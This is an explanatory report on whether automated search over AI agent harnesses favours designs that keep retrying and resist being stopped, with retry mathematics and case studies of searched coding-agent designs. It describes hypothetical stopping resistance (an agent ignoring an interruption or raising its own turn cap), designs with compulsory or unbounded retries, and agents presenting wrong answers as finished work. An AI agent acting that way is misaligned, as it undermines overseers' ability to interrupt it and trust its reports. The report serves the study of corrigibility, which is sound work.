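# Persistence and resistance to stopping in AI agent designs found by automated search

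## Agents, harnesses and automated design search

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop: it acts through tools, such as a command line or a file editor, reads the results and acts again. The program around the model, called its harness, sets the prompts, tools, memory, checks and stopping rules. Programmers used to write every harness by hand. In the last few years, researchers have begun to automate this with a search that proposes a harness, scores it on a set of tasks and builds on the versions that solve more of them. Trying again after a failure usually raises the score, so the search may favour designs that retry, use all the resources they are given and put off finishing. Nobody has yet directly tested whether it also produces agents that are harder for people to stop.

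### What a harness does

A language model on its own only produces text. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists four things a program must add to turn the model into an agent: a loop that alternates reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; management of the context (the text the model sees at each step); and control mechanisms, including limits and verification. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness also determines when a run may stop, and *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) adds that it determines what happens when a person presses Stop. Much of an agent's apparent willingness to stop is therefore ordinary program code.

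Harnesses vary greatly in size. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven, from mini-SWE-agent, a research tool with a core of about 100 lines, to OpenAI's Codex, with about 1.1 million lines. They treat the older word "scaffold" as a near-synonym for "harness". An evaluation harness is a different kind of program, which runs a finished agent on test tasks.

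The choice of harness can greatly affect how well an agent performs. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) collects leaderboard figures for TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks. The same model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 58.0% of the tasks in the harness Claude Code and 74.7% in another called Terminus-KIRA. Differences this large are the reason to search for better harnesses.

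In an example from the developer documentation of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a user asks a coding agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. The model first requests a test run, and the harness runs the tests and returns the output, which shows three failures. On the second turn, the model requests the source file and its test file. On the third, it edits the source and runs the tests again, and all three pass. Its fourth reply reports that the bug is fixed and requests no tool, so the harness ends the run.

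Here the tests are the checker, a general term for whatever determines whether an attempt succeeded. A checker can also be a second model that reads the work.

### Four places where a run can end

A termination condition is any rule that ends a run. The auth.ts run ended because the model declared it had finished. It could also have ended because the harness reached a limit set in its code, an outside evaluator's timeout expired, or a person interrupted it. Different people control each of these conditions.

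The model chooses when to declare that it has finished, and its developer can shift that habit by training, but the harness's author decides what counts as a declaration and whether to accept it. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, reports that Codex, like Anthropic's agents, returns control to the user when the model sends a message without a tool request. Mini-SWE-agent instead requires a fixed submission command. Hermes, a harness from Nous Research, has a guard that continues the run if the model has changed code and then offers a final answer without fresh evidence that the code works. An automated search that writes harness code can also set such rules. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, a candidate harness may return feedback to the model before accepting a submission.

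Coded limits cap a run's budget, which is the steps, tokens, money or time it may use. Anthropic's kit lets the developer cap turns or dollars. A cap of two turns would have stopped the auth.ts run before the edit. With no cap, the loop continues until the model finishes. A run can exceed the dollar cap by the cost of one response, plus whatever any subordinate agents spend before they stop, because the program checks spending only after each response arrives. Barbaste and colleagues found default caps of 100 turns in Google's Gemini CLI and 90 iterations in Hermes, but no default cap in two other harnesses, Pi and OpenCode. Whoever writes or configures the harness can change these limits, and so can a search if the limits are in code it may edit.

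Benchmarks also set time limits outside the harness. Harbor's *Task Structure* describes a common arrangement in which the task's author sets the agent's time limit in the task's configuration file, and the person running the evaluation can override it. A software library from Prime Intellect ignores these limits by default, on the grounds that enforcing them confuses a model's ability with the speed of its servers. One setting restores the limits and another multiplies them. *HarnessFlow* (2026), a search method, gives every harness it compares on a benchmark the same deadline. A candidate therefore can't win by getting a longer limit, though it can still win by using more of the time allowed.

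An interruption is a message or signal during a run from a user or operator that tells the agent to stop or change course. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes two forms. Pressing Esc cancels the running tool call and leaves the agent waiting for its next instruction. If the user types a correction instead, the harness queues it, and the model reads it once any running tool calls finish. The harness's author decides what pressing Esc does, but a search may also be able to rewrite that code. TerminalBench-2 tasks require the agent to work alone from a single instruction, so nobody interrupts it, and a fault in the code that handles interruptions would not lower a design's score.

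How a run ended is separate from whether it succeeded. In the tests of robot-control agents in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), an interactive run can end because the agent decides to stop, a condition in the environment is met, the budget runs out or an error occurs. The evaluator then inspects the result without relying on what the agent declared. Harbor's tasks finish with a test script that writes a reward, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. A design's benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of tasks that it solves.

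### How automated search finds a harness

A design search is an automated loop that proposes harnesses, scores them on tasks and builds on the better ones. It starts from a seed design, usually a harness that people wrote. *PluginRSI* (2026) states the loop compactly. Let $J(H)$ be the measured score of harness $H$, let $\hat H_t$ be the best harness found before round $t$, and let $\mathcal{T}_{\hat H_t}$ be the records of its runs. A second agent, the proposer $\Phi$, reads both and writes the next candidate:

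$$H_t \sim \Phi\left(\cdot \mid \hat H_t, \mathcal{T}_{\hat H_t}\right)$$

The program scores $H_t$ and repeats. After a fixed number of rounds it returns the harness with the highest $J$.

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) introduced Meta Agent Search, the usual starting point for histories of the field. Earlier methods had mostly tuned the wording of prompts. In Meta Agent Search, a "meta agent" writes the whole agent as a Python function, using a framework of under 100 lines. The meta agent reads an archive of earlier designs, describes a new idea, implements it and reviews it twice for novelty. The program tests the design on validation questions, and the meta agent gets up to five attempts to fix errors. The design then joins the archive with its score, even if it did worse than earlier designs, because a weak design may contain an idea that a later one can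 use. After 30 rounds on a mathematics benchmark, the best design answered 53.4% of the test questions correctly, against 39.0% for the best hand-made design tested. The experiments used only single questions with single answers, so they provide little evidence about long runs or how to stop them.

Later searches moved to agents that do extended work on a computer, among them the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) and Agentic Harness Engineering (2026). Meta-Harness, from Lee and colleagues, is a good example of the current form. Its proposer is a coding agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6. It can access a folder containing the source code, scores and full run records of every earlier candidate. In each round, the proposer chooses which files to read (a median of 82 per round in the TerminalBench-2 search), forms a hypothesis about why earlier designs failed and writes one or more new harnesses.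 A quick test discards candidates that do not load. Meta-Harness evaluates the rest, saves the results in the folder and starts the next round. A typical search tries about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds and takes a few hours.

On TerminalBench-2, this procedure started from Terminus-KIRA and a second hand-built harness, and reached 76.4% with Opus 4.6, against 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA. The difference is about one and a half tasks out of 89, and Lee and colleagues searched and tested on the same tasks, so it is weak evidence of an improvement. The proposer's edits during the search matter more here. In at least two rounds, the proposer rewrote the harness's rule for accepting a task as complete. The winning design did not change that rule, but nothing in the set-up prohibited changing it.

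Lee and colleagues state the goal of the search as

$$R(H) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(\tau, x) \,\right], \qquad H^* = \arg\max_{H} R(H)$$

Here $M$ is a fixed language model and $x$ is a task from the distribution $\mathcal{X}$. Running $M$ inside the harness $H$ on $x$ produces a trajectory $\tau$, the record of the run, and $r$ is the reward for it. $R(H)$ is the average reward over tasks and runs, and the search is for the harness $H^*$ that maximizes it. On a pass-or-fail benchmark, $R(H)$ is the expected success rate.

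The formula has no term for cost or for obeying a stop. The reward $r$ could account for both, since it takes the whole trajectory as input and could penalise each token used or any failure to stop when told. A pass-or-fail reward does neither, so the agent gets a reward of 1 whether it solves the task at step 4 or step 400, provided that no limit ends the run first.

Some searches optimise for cost as well as performance. Lee and colleagues used a Pareto frontier, the set of designs that no other candidate beats on one measure without doing worse on the other, to trade accuracy against the amount of text the model must read. *SoL-Pi* (2026) describes a search that aims to reduce token use while checking that task performance holds. But most searches leave cost out. Hu and colleagues listed cost, latency and safety as possible objectives, but optimised only performance and left multi-objective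 search to future work. Madžar and Mekterović (2026), in a survey that shares the title *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* with Hu's paper, classify 33 methods by the feedback that drives them. Two include cost in that feedback, and a third scores designs under a budget. None of the 33 entries mentions whether an agent stops when told to.

Adding such a term would take more work than adding a cost term. Every run produces a bill, so the data for a cost term already exist. But the expectation in the formula is taken over the tasks in $\mathcal{X}$, and if none of them includes an interruption, obedience to interruptions can't be measured or rewarded. Adding the term therefore also requires building tasks in which somebody tells the agent to stop.

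### From persistence to corrigibility

Persistence means continuing to work on a task after a failure or a first answer, within the limits given. If one of the auth.ts tests had failed again and the agent had made another edit, that would have been persistence, and most users would have welcomed it. Stopping resistance means continuing after a termination condition or interruption that should have ended the run, or acting to prevent it from taking effect. An agent shows stopping resistance if it starts a new attempt after the user has pressed Esc, or if it raises its own turn cap during a run without permission. Neither case requires the model to want to continue. For example, the first can happen because a retry loop never checks for a cancel signal.

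The guard in Hermes counts as persistence, though it is close to resistance. It overrides the model when the model declares the task finished, but it does so because its developers decided that an unverified finish should not end the run.

In AI safety theory, a system is corrigible if it accepts correction, interruption and shutdown by those responsible for it. An agent's corrigibility depends on both the model and the harness, because a model that would follow an instruction to stop will not stop if the harness does not pass the instruction on.

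The argument that automated search could erode corrigibility runs through four links:

1. Selecting harnesses by benchmark score favours persistence.
2. A search that favours persistence loosens or removes the limits on a run where it is able to edit them.
3. The resulting designs obey a user's interruption less reliably than the seed designs they came from.
4. That unreliability amounts to a loss of corrigibility, and is more than an ordinary software fault.

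An agent can be persistent without resisting being stopped. A harness might retry until its ninetieth step and still halt immediately when the user presses Esc, because separate code handles the keypress. In that case, selection would have produced persistence without changing how the agent responds to interruption. There is good evidence that benchmark scores reward persistence, but no published experiment has compared designs found by search with the designs the search started from on whether they stop when told to.

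## Why a success score favours designs that keep trying

A pass-or-fail benchmark score favours persistence partly because a second attempt can turn a failure into a success, and the score doesn't penalise the extra attempt. How much a second attempt raises the score depends on how often the model can solve the task and on whether the agent can distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### Repeated attempts with a perfect checker

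Suppose an agent solves a task with probability $p$ on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and a perfect checker reports after each one whether it succeeded. All $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so at least one succeeds with probability

$$S_k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p = 0.3$, the chance of at least one success is 0.30 with one attempt, 0.66 with three and 0.83 with five. The $k$-th attempt adds $p(1-p)^{k-1}$, which is always positive but shrinks quickly. The second attempt adds 21 percentage points, the fifth adds 7 and the tenth about 1. An agent allowed five attempts makes only 2.8 on average, because it stops at its first success.

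Pass@1 is an agent's average success rate in a single run, and pass@k is the share of tasks it solves at least once in $k$ runs. If a harness makes up to five attempts within one run and returns the first that the checker accepts, its pass@1 equals the pass@5 of the same agent making one attempt per run. A search that ranks designs by pass@1 will therefore rank this harness above an otherwise identical one that tries only once.

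However, selection by score strongly favours the first few retries and hardly favours later ones. On a benchmark of 89 tasks with $p = 0.3$, chance alone moves a measured score by about 5 points (one standard error). A search can easily detect the 36 points gained by going from one attempt to three, but it can't reliably detect the single point that a tenth attempt adds. The score doesn't penalise later retries either, so a retry loop with a limit of fifty could survive.

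Two papers from 2024 showed that retrying can raise a language model's accuracy. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues where each project's own tests check the solutions. The model solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, compared elaborate coding agents with three simple ones on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The first simple agent called the model up to five times, stopping when its code passed the example tests. The second did the same but raised the randomness of the output with each call, and the third started with a cheap model and moved to a more expensive one after each failure. The second was about as accurate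 as the best elaborate agent, and one of the elaborate agents cost over 50 times as much to run. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that accuracy alone cannot identify progress in agent design, because retrying raises it. The same objection applies to an automated search that scores designs only on accuracy.

### Tasks that no number of attempts will solve

Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. If task $i$ has success probability $p_i$, the expected score over $N$ tasks is

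$$\bar S_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

A task with $p_i = 0$ adds nothing to the score however large $k$ is, so the score can never exceed the share of tasks with $p_i > 0$. If a fifth of the tasks are impossible for the model and it solves each of the others with probability 0.3 on each attempt, the score is 0.24 after one attempt and 0.67 after five, and it approaches 0.80 as $k$ grows.

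Differences in difficulty also make the share of problems solved rise more slowly towards its ceiling as attempts increase. If every SWE-bench Lite issue had been equally hard for DeepSeek's model, with a success probability of $p = 0.159$ per attempt, five attempts would have solved 58% of them and 250 would have solved practically all. Brown and colleagues measured 30% with five attempts and 56% with 250. At the extreme, the Pythia models solved none of a set of competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

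Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, used pass@k to find out what a better harness changes. They ran each task $n$ times, counted the $c$ successes and estimated pass@k for that task as

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Researchers calculated the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only failures, for harnesses before and after optimisation with Meta-Harness. On LawBench, where the model predicts criminal charges, optimisation raised GPT-OSS-20B's single-attempt score by 25 points. With 64 attempts each, the optimised harness led the original by only 3 points. Most of the single-attempt gain came from tasks that the original harness already solved some of the time. On those tasks, a better harness and more attempts fix the same failures. On a chemistry benchmark, 68 of 100 tasks stayed unsolved after 64 attempts, even with the optimised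 harness.

A change of harness can also solve a task that retrying cannot. One question in Kim and colleagues' tests concerned the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original harness repeated the question as its second search query and never found the necessary page in 128 runs. The optimised harness searched for what its first query had identified, reached the page in 125 runs and answered correctly in 122. Kim and colleagues capped both harnesses at four model calls and two searches in their main runs on this benchmark, so the improvement came from a better query, not more work. Success scores reward changes like this as well as persistence.

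### A checker that accepts wrong answers

An agent at work rarely has the tests that will decide its grade. It has to rely on tests it writes itself, or on its own reading of the result. Suppose this weaker checker accepts every right answer but also accepts a share $f$ of wrong ones. An attempt can then end in three ways. It is right and accepted with probability $p$, wrong and accepted with probability $(1-p)f$, and rejected with probability $(1-p)(1-f)$. Only a rejection leads to another attempt. With unlimited retries the checker eventually accepts something, and the probability that it is right is

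$$S_\infty = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

For $p = 0.3$ and $f = 0.2$, $S_\infty$ is $0.30/0.44$, or about 0.68. After $k$ attempts the success rate is $S_\infty\left[1 - \big((1-p)(1-f)\big)^k\right]$, which gives the following figures.

| Attempts allowed | Right, perfect checker | Right, faulty checker | Wrong but accepted, faulty checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
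| 5 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

Retrying still never lowers the score in this model, because the denominator of $S_\infty$ is at most 1. But accepted errors, shown in the last column, more than double. A user would usually prefer an agent that reports failure to one that presents a wrong answer as finished work. A pass-or-fail benchmark gives both a zero, so the rise in accepted errors doesn't affect which design wins.

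Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how penalizing those errors affects the best number of attempts. They used HumanEval's original tests to accept or reject programs, and a much larger set of tests to determine which accepted programs were correct. When the penalty for accepting a wrong program was four times the reward for accepting a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even though the calculation ignored the cost of computing.

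In their mathematical model, the best number of attempts is small because the agent doesn't know how hard the task is, and each rejection is evidence that it is hard. If the agent knew $p$, its probability of success on each attempt, every attempt would have the same expected value, and it should either continue until the checker accepted an answer or never start. With values that Stroebl and colleagues estimated for Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy (success probability 0.87), the rest are hard (0.13), and the checker accepts a quarter of wrong answers. One rejection raises the probability that the task is hard from 42% to 83%, and a second raises it to 97%. On a hard task, an attempt produces an accepted wrong answer 22% of the time and a right answer only 13% of the time. If an accepted wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer earns, a second attempt is worth making but a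 third is not. Without that penalty, every further attempt has a positive expected value.

### When stopping pays

The general rule is to continue while the expected gain from another attempt exceeds its cost. Let $V$ be the value of a success, $L$ the loss from a wrong answer that the checker accepts, $C$ the cost of one more attempt, and $\hat p$ the agent's current estimate of its chance of success. The agent should try again if

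$$\hat p\,V - (1-\hat p)\,f\,L > C$$

Each failure lowers $\hat p$, so the left side falls until it reaches $C$. With a perfect checker ($f = 0$), a success worth 1, and a task that is impossible with probability 0.2 and otherwise has $p = 0.3$, $\hat p$ is 0.24 before the first attempt and 0.096 after six failures. If $C = 0.10$, the agent should then give up. If $C = 0.01$, it should continue until the fourteenth failure. If $C = 0$, it should never stop, because $\hat p$ never reaches zero.

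In a pass-or-fail benchmark's score, both $C$ and $L$ are zero. Each task also usually has its own time limit, so an hour spent on a hopeless task doesn't reduce the time available for the next one. Giving up before the limit therefore does nothing to improve the agent's score.

Selection need not produce agents that never give up, because quitting at step 10 and running to the time limit both score zero on a task the model cannot solve. The pressure to persist comes from tasks where success is possible but uncertain. Since the agent can't tell in advance which tasks those are, a general habit of continuing can raise its score on those tasks without lowering it on the others.

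### What the score leaves out of the bill

If the score leaves out cost, a search should tend to find designs that cost more to run. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) found this in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, where they tested Meta Agent Search, the method of Hu and colleagues, and two variants that showed the meta agent fewer of its earlier designs. The agents from all three searches cost more per question, on average, than those in the starting library. The best agents from the three searches answered between 52.2% and 55.9% of test questions correctly, averaged over four sets of questions, compared with 49.0% for the best hand-made agent in the library.

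Whether the extra accuracy is worth the money depends on how often somebody will use the agent. If the search costs $C_0$, and the resulting agent costs $c$ per question and answers a share $a$ correctly, then the cost of each right answer over $n$ questions is

$$\frac{C_0 + nc}{na}$$

As $n$ grows, this falls towards $c/a$. If $c/a$ is no lower than the same ratio for the hand-made agent, the search never pays for itself. El and colleagues found that the search broke even on only two of the four sets, after about 15,000 questions and with only one of the variants. On the other two, no amount of use would have recovered the cost of the search. The higher running costs are consistent with selection favouring designs that do more work per question, but the extra work may not be retries, since longer prompts or additional reviewing steps would also raise costs.

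The extra computing time and tokens that persistence can use are easier to see in agents that write kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a graphics chip. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents up to 30 minutes for each of 210 kernels on an Nvidia A100. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 87% of them correctly and used 1.45 million tokens per success. AKO4all, a specialised agent with the same model, got 83% right and used 5.20 million tokens per success. AKO4all worked for a total of 83 hours, compared with 33 for Claude Code. Across all the specialised agents, the average was 4.99 million tokens per success, compared with 1.45 to 3.33 million for Claude Code with various models.

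Zang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the specialised agents' continued search for a faster kernel after they have a correct one. This search had some effect, as AKO4all's kernels ran at 0.97 times the speed of the reference versions and Claude Code's at 0.78 times, although each figure covers only the kernels that the agent got right. People designed these agents, so the figures are not direct evidence about automated search, but they do show that agents can keep using tokens after they can no longer improve a pass-or-fail score. Zang and colleagues warn that ranking agents by accuracy and speed alone can reward a search policy that nobody could afford to use.

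### Redesigning the harness or simply trying again

A design search runs the same tasks many times, so an improvement during the search might come from a better harness or just from the additional attempts. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by giving each of several methods five runs per task. It used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of TerminalBench-2, and three models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. All methods began with the same minimal harness, which gave the model a command line and no other tool. The paper averaged the results over two repetitions.

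Parallel sampling used the budget for five independent runs with the harness unchanged. Sequential refinement also left the harness unchanged, but showed the model a summary of its previous run before each new one. Harness evolution, a design search based on Agentic Harness Engineering, ran all the tasks, had a second agent revise the shared harness, and repeated this for five rounds. The fourth method, harness scaling, revised the harness separately for each task.

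Wang and colleagues ran the comparison with the benchmark's unit tests, which let a method see which runs had passed and choose among them, and without the tests, so that the model had to judge its own work. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved across the three models.

| Method | Without tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original harness | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
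| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

With tests, parallel sampling, which makes five plain attempts at each task, raised the score by 14 points, while harness evolution raised it by 2. The two scores are calculated differently. Parallel sampling gets credit for a task if any of its five runs passed, and the tests that chose the run also graded it. The 69.7% for harness evolution is the success rate of a single run with the best harness the search had found. The comparison is therefore about how to use five runs per task, and repeating the attempt raised the score more than redesigning the harness did. Counting every task that a method solved at least once narrows the gap, to 79.0% for harness evolution against 82.0% for parallel sampling. For GPT-5.4 alone,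 harness evolution was slightly ahead on this measure.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether an evolved harness helps on tasks that were not used in the search. They ran the search on 45 tasks, chose the best harness on another 10 and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% with both the original and the evolved harness. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed level and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. With only 34 test tasks, an improvement of a few points could have gone unnoticed, but not a large one. When they doubled the budget to ten runs with Claude Opus 4.6, the evolved harness scored 0.3 points below the original on the unseen tasks.

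Wang and colleagues conclude that the gains of harness evolution come largely from making multiple attempts. This is good evidence that repetition raises a success score when the model and harness stay the same, but weaker evidence that a search will build repetition into its designs. A single run with the evolved harness scored 69.7%, but it should have scored close to 82% if the harness had captured the whole benefit of five checked attempts.

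A checker was probably what was missing, because the evolved harness had to do its final run without seeing the tests. When no method had tests, making five attempts and letting the model pick its favourite gained only 4 points over a single attempt. That figure is a better guide to what a design can gain by retrying inside a run, and it suggests that the pressure towards persistence is much stronger where the agent can reliably check its work.

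### Long games

Wang and colleagues found the opposite ranking in a second set of experiments, which used ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small visual games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Each agent had 2,000 actions per game. In sequential refinement, the agent could revise its strategy but not its harness. In harness scaling, it could also add to its harness during the game, such as by writing itself notes and tools. Changing the harness raised the average score from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra.

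ARC-AGI-3's scoring rule penalises persistence. For each level of a game, it squares the ratio of the actions a human needed to the actions the agent needed, with a cap slightly above the human level, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as the human gets only a quarter of the credit. In one game, when GPT-5.6 Terra could change only its notes, it misread the symbols on the screen and spent 1,320 actions trying combinations on the second level without solving it. When it could also write tools, it wrote one that compared the symbols exactly, and it finished all six levels in 256 actions.

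EdgeBench, the other benchmark in these experiments, uses a scoring rule that favours agents that keep working. The agent has 12 hours to write and improve a program that plays a game such as NetHack, and its final score is the best that any version achieved. Continuing to work can therefore never lower the score. Revising the harness helped here too, though less. The average over five games rose from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4.

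These results limit how far the Terminal-Bench finding extends. When tasks are long and unfamiliar and the environment gives detailed feedback, changing the harness can achieve more than spending the same budget on further attempts. But each agent revised its harness for the one game it was playing, and the experiments did not test whether the revised harness would help on another game.

### When persistence lowers a score

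The retry formulas assume that attempts are independent, that the checker never rejects a right answer and that time does not run out. When any of these assumptions fails, further attempts can stop raising the score or lower it.

An agent with weak self-checking may replace a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose its current answer is right with probability $s$, and a revision spoils a right answer with probability $a$ and repairs a wrong one with probability $b$. The revision lowers the success rate whenever $sa > (1-s)b$. An agent that is already right three-quarters of the time must therefore repair wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which it spoils right ones for revision to help. In Wang and colleagues' experiment without tests, GPT-5.4 started near that level. It solved 75.3% of tasks in one attempt and 73.0% after sequential refinement, which always returned the latest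 version. The drop is about two tasks out of 89, so it may be chance, but four additional attempts did not improve the result. Claude Opus 4.6 did no better without tests when allowed ten attempts than when allowed five.

Repeated attempts also help less when they are too similar. If every attempt copies the first, the success rate stays at $p$ however many the agent makes. Zang and colleagues compared five independent attempts with a fixed procedure in which the model saw its error messages and corrected its code. On 50 kernels from vLLM, a program for serving language models, the independent attempts solved 14 and the correction procedure solved 12. Among the kernels that both methods failed, successive corrected versions were 88% similar, against 36% for the independent attempts, because the model was patching one idea when it needed a different one. Across all 210 kernels, however, the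 correction procedure solved more than the independent attempts did, so feedback was useful overall.

A success score doesn't directly count the time an agent uses, but a time limit can make excessive checking lower the score. An agent that keeps repeating checks may have nothing to submit when the limit arrives, and the timeout then counts as a failure. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent had to train an image classifier but spent so many turns waiting for and checking on a slow download that it never began training. In another, it used up much of its time for building a compiler by repeatedly pausing to see whether the build had finished. Wang and colleagues report that the agent revising the harness often replaced such loops with short command plans, after which both tasks passed. They also counted runs that ended in a technical fault, such as a test environment crash, as failures, and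 longer runs have more time to encounter such faults.

Selection can work against pointless repetition. In *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*, Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (2026) divided an agent's instructions into four parts and optimised each separately on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. Only optimising the part that controls the agent's loop made a clear difference, raising success from 64.2% to 76.1% on 134 test tasks. A second run with twice the search budget reached 72.4%, a smaller gain that was not statistically significant. The useful rules included stopping once the goal was met and not repeating an action that had had no effect. The search selected the stopping rule using a pass-or-fail score, presumably because an agent with a limited number of steps does better if it wastes fewer of them.

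## What searched designs do about retrying and finishing

A success score rewards better tools and search queries as well as persistence, so we have to read the designs a search produced to find out what it favoured. Four searches over coding agents are useful for this. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, had agents rewrite their own code and kept every version that could still edit code. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, extended that method so that an agent can compare several runs before it edits itself. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, had one agent analyse past runs and another revise the harness. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* describes HPO, a search that alternates between revising the harness and training the model. Claude Opus 4.8 proposes the harness changes, except in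 a variant called Self-HPO, where the model being trained proposes them.

Besides TerminalBench-2, these searches used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues that people have checked, and Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages.

| Search | Model doing the tasks | Benchmark | Seed | Best design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified (subset) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
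| Darwin Gödel Machine | o3-mini | Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Polyglot | 50.8% | 93.3% |
| Agentic Harness Engineering | GPT-5.4 | TerminalBench-2 | 69.7% | 77.0% |
| Self-HPO | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified | 61.0% | 69.5% |
| HPO | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified | 61.0% | 71.6% |

The size of a gain depends heavily on the starting agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine began with a very simple agent and reached 50.0%, about the same as OpenHands, a hand-built agent that solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks with the same model. The HPO figures also include the effect of training. Without that training, Self-HPO's harness raised the model's score only from 61.0% to 64.5%.

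### From one attempt to three

The seed agent of the Darwin Gödel Machine gave the model a command line, an editor that could only show or overwrite whole files, and a single prompt. Its main routine called the model once and, when the model finished, submitted whatever changes it had made. The search produced one new agent in each of its 80 rounds. Zhang and colleagues print the six code edits that lead from the seed to the best agent on SWE-bench. Two improved the file editor, and the other four changed how the agent retries.

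The earliest edit added a loop of up to three attempts. After each attempt, the harness checked whether the patch (the set of code changes) was empty or altered only test files. If so, it restored the project to its original state and called the model again with a note about the problem. The loop ended once a patch passed this check.

A later edit removed that early exit. The new loop continues while the agent has made fewer than three attempts and has fewer than three valid patches. Each attempt yields at most one patch, so the loop always makes three attempts, even if the first patch is perfect. If each attempt had a 0.9 probability of producing a valid patch, the old loop would make 1.11 attempts on average. The harness runs the project's existing tests on each patch, and a second model compares the candidates and picks one. The last edit uses the second model only to break ties between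 the patches with the best test scores. It also shows each new attempt the earlier patches and their test results.

The additional attempts make sense because a patch that passes a project's existing tests may still be wrong. Those tests can show that a patch broke something, but they often can't show that it fixed the reported issue. The agent that the same search found on Polyglot also has three attempts, but it runs the tests after each one and stops as soon as they all pass.

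The remaining edit deals with conversations that have grown too long for the model. In the seed, the call to the model failed with an error. The edited harness summarises the older messages and tries again, and the printed code doesn't count these retries. If the summary and the two latest messages were still too long, the function would keep calling itself until Python's limit on nested calls or an outside time limit ended the run. Every other retry in the six edits has its own limit. Recovering from an overflow counts as persistence, since an overflow is a technical fault and not an instruction to stop, but the edit shows that an unbounded retry can get into a winning design.

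Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent endless loops by telling the model suggesting improvements not to use "while True", which repeats until something inside the loop ends it. One of the six edits contains such a loop anyway. It is harmless because it stops at the end of the file it reads, but it shows that the instruction was not enforced.

Retrying can't explain the whole gain. One agent in the archive, which added an editor that replaces a chosen piece of text, scored 40.5%. Another, with a different version of fine-grained editing, scored only 23.3%. The winning agent has both the text-replacement editor and the retry loop, and no experiment separates their effects. Zhang and colleagues report that the higher-scoring agents cost more to run than the seed, though some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones.

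The retry loop also stays in place when somebody changes the model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the seed agent solved 19.0% of the tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. Anyone who reuses the evolved harness for its higher score also gets its three compulsory attempts.

### Holding back the first submission

HPO starts from mini-SWE-agent, which has simple stopping rules. It checks the step limit before each model call and, if the limit has been reached, ends the run with an empty submission, even if the agent has already edited the code. After each command, it checks whether the output begins with a fixed submission line. If so, it accepts the rest of the output as the final patch without inspecting it.

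The harness that HPO selected in its second round keeps the seed's prompts and basic loop. It replaces only the function that carries out a single step, which now does the following:

1. If the step or time limit is close and the agent has not submitted anything, the harness adds a message telling the model to stop exploring and submit its best edit. The step then continues as usual.
2. If the model submits an empty patch, the harness holds it back once and asks for a real change. The message also explains how to include newly created files, which an ordinary listing of changes leaves out.
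3. The harness holds back the first submission that gets past the empty-patch check. It asks the model to compare the names and function signatures in its patch with those in the project's tests.
4. When the harness is ready to accept a submission, it checks whether the patch fits the original code. If not, it submits the sandbox's own record of the changes instead.

The harness can delay the finish by holding back a submission, but at most twice in a run, because each of the two holds can happen only once and only if enough of the budget remains. Neither hold resets the step counter. The third check includes a message to the model that its next submission will go through.

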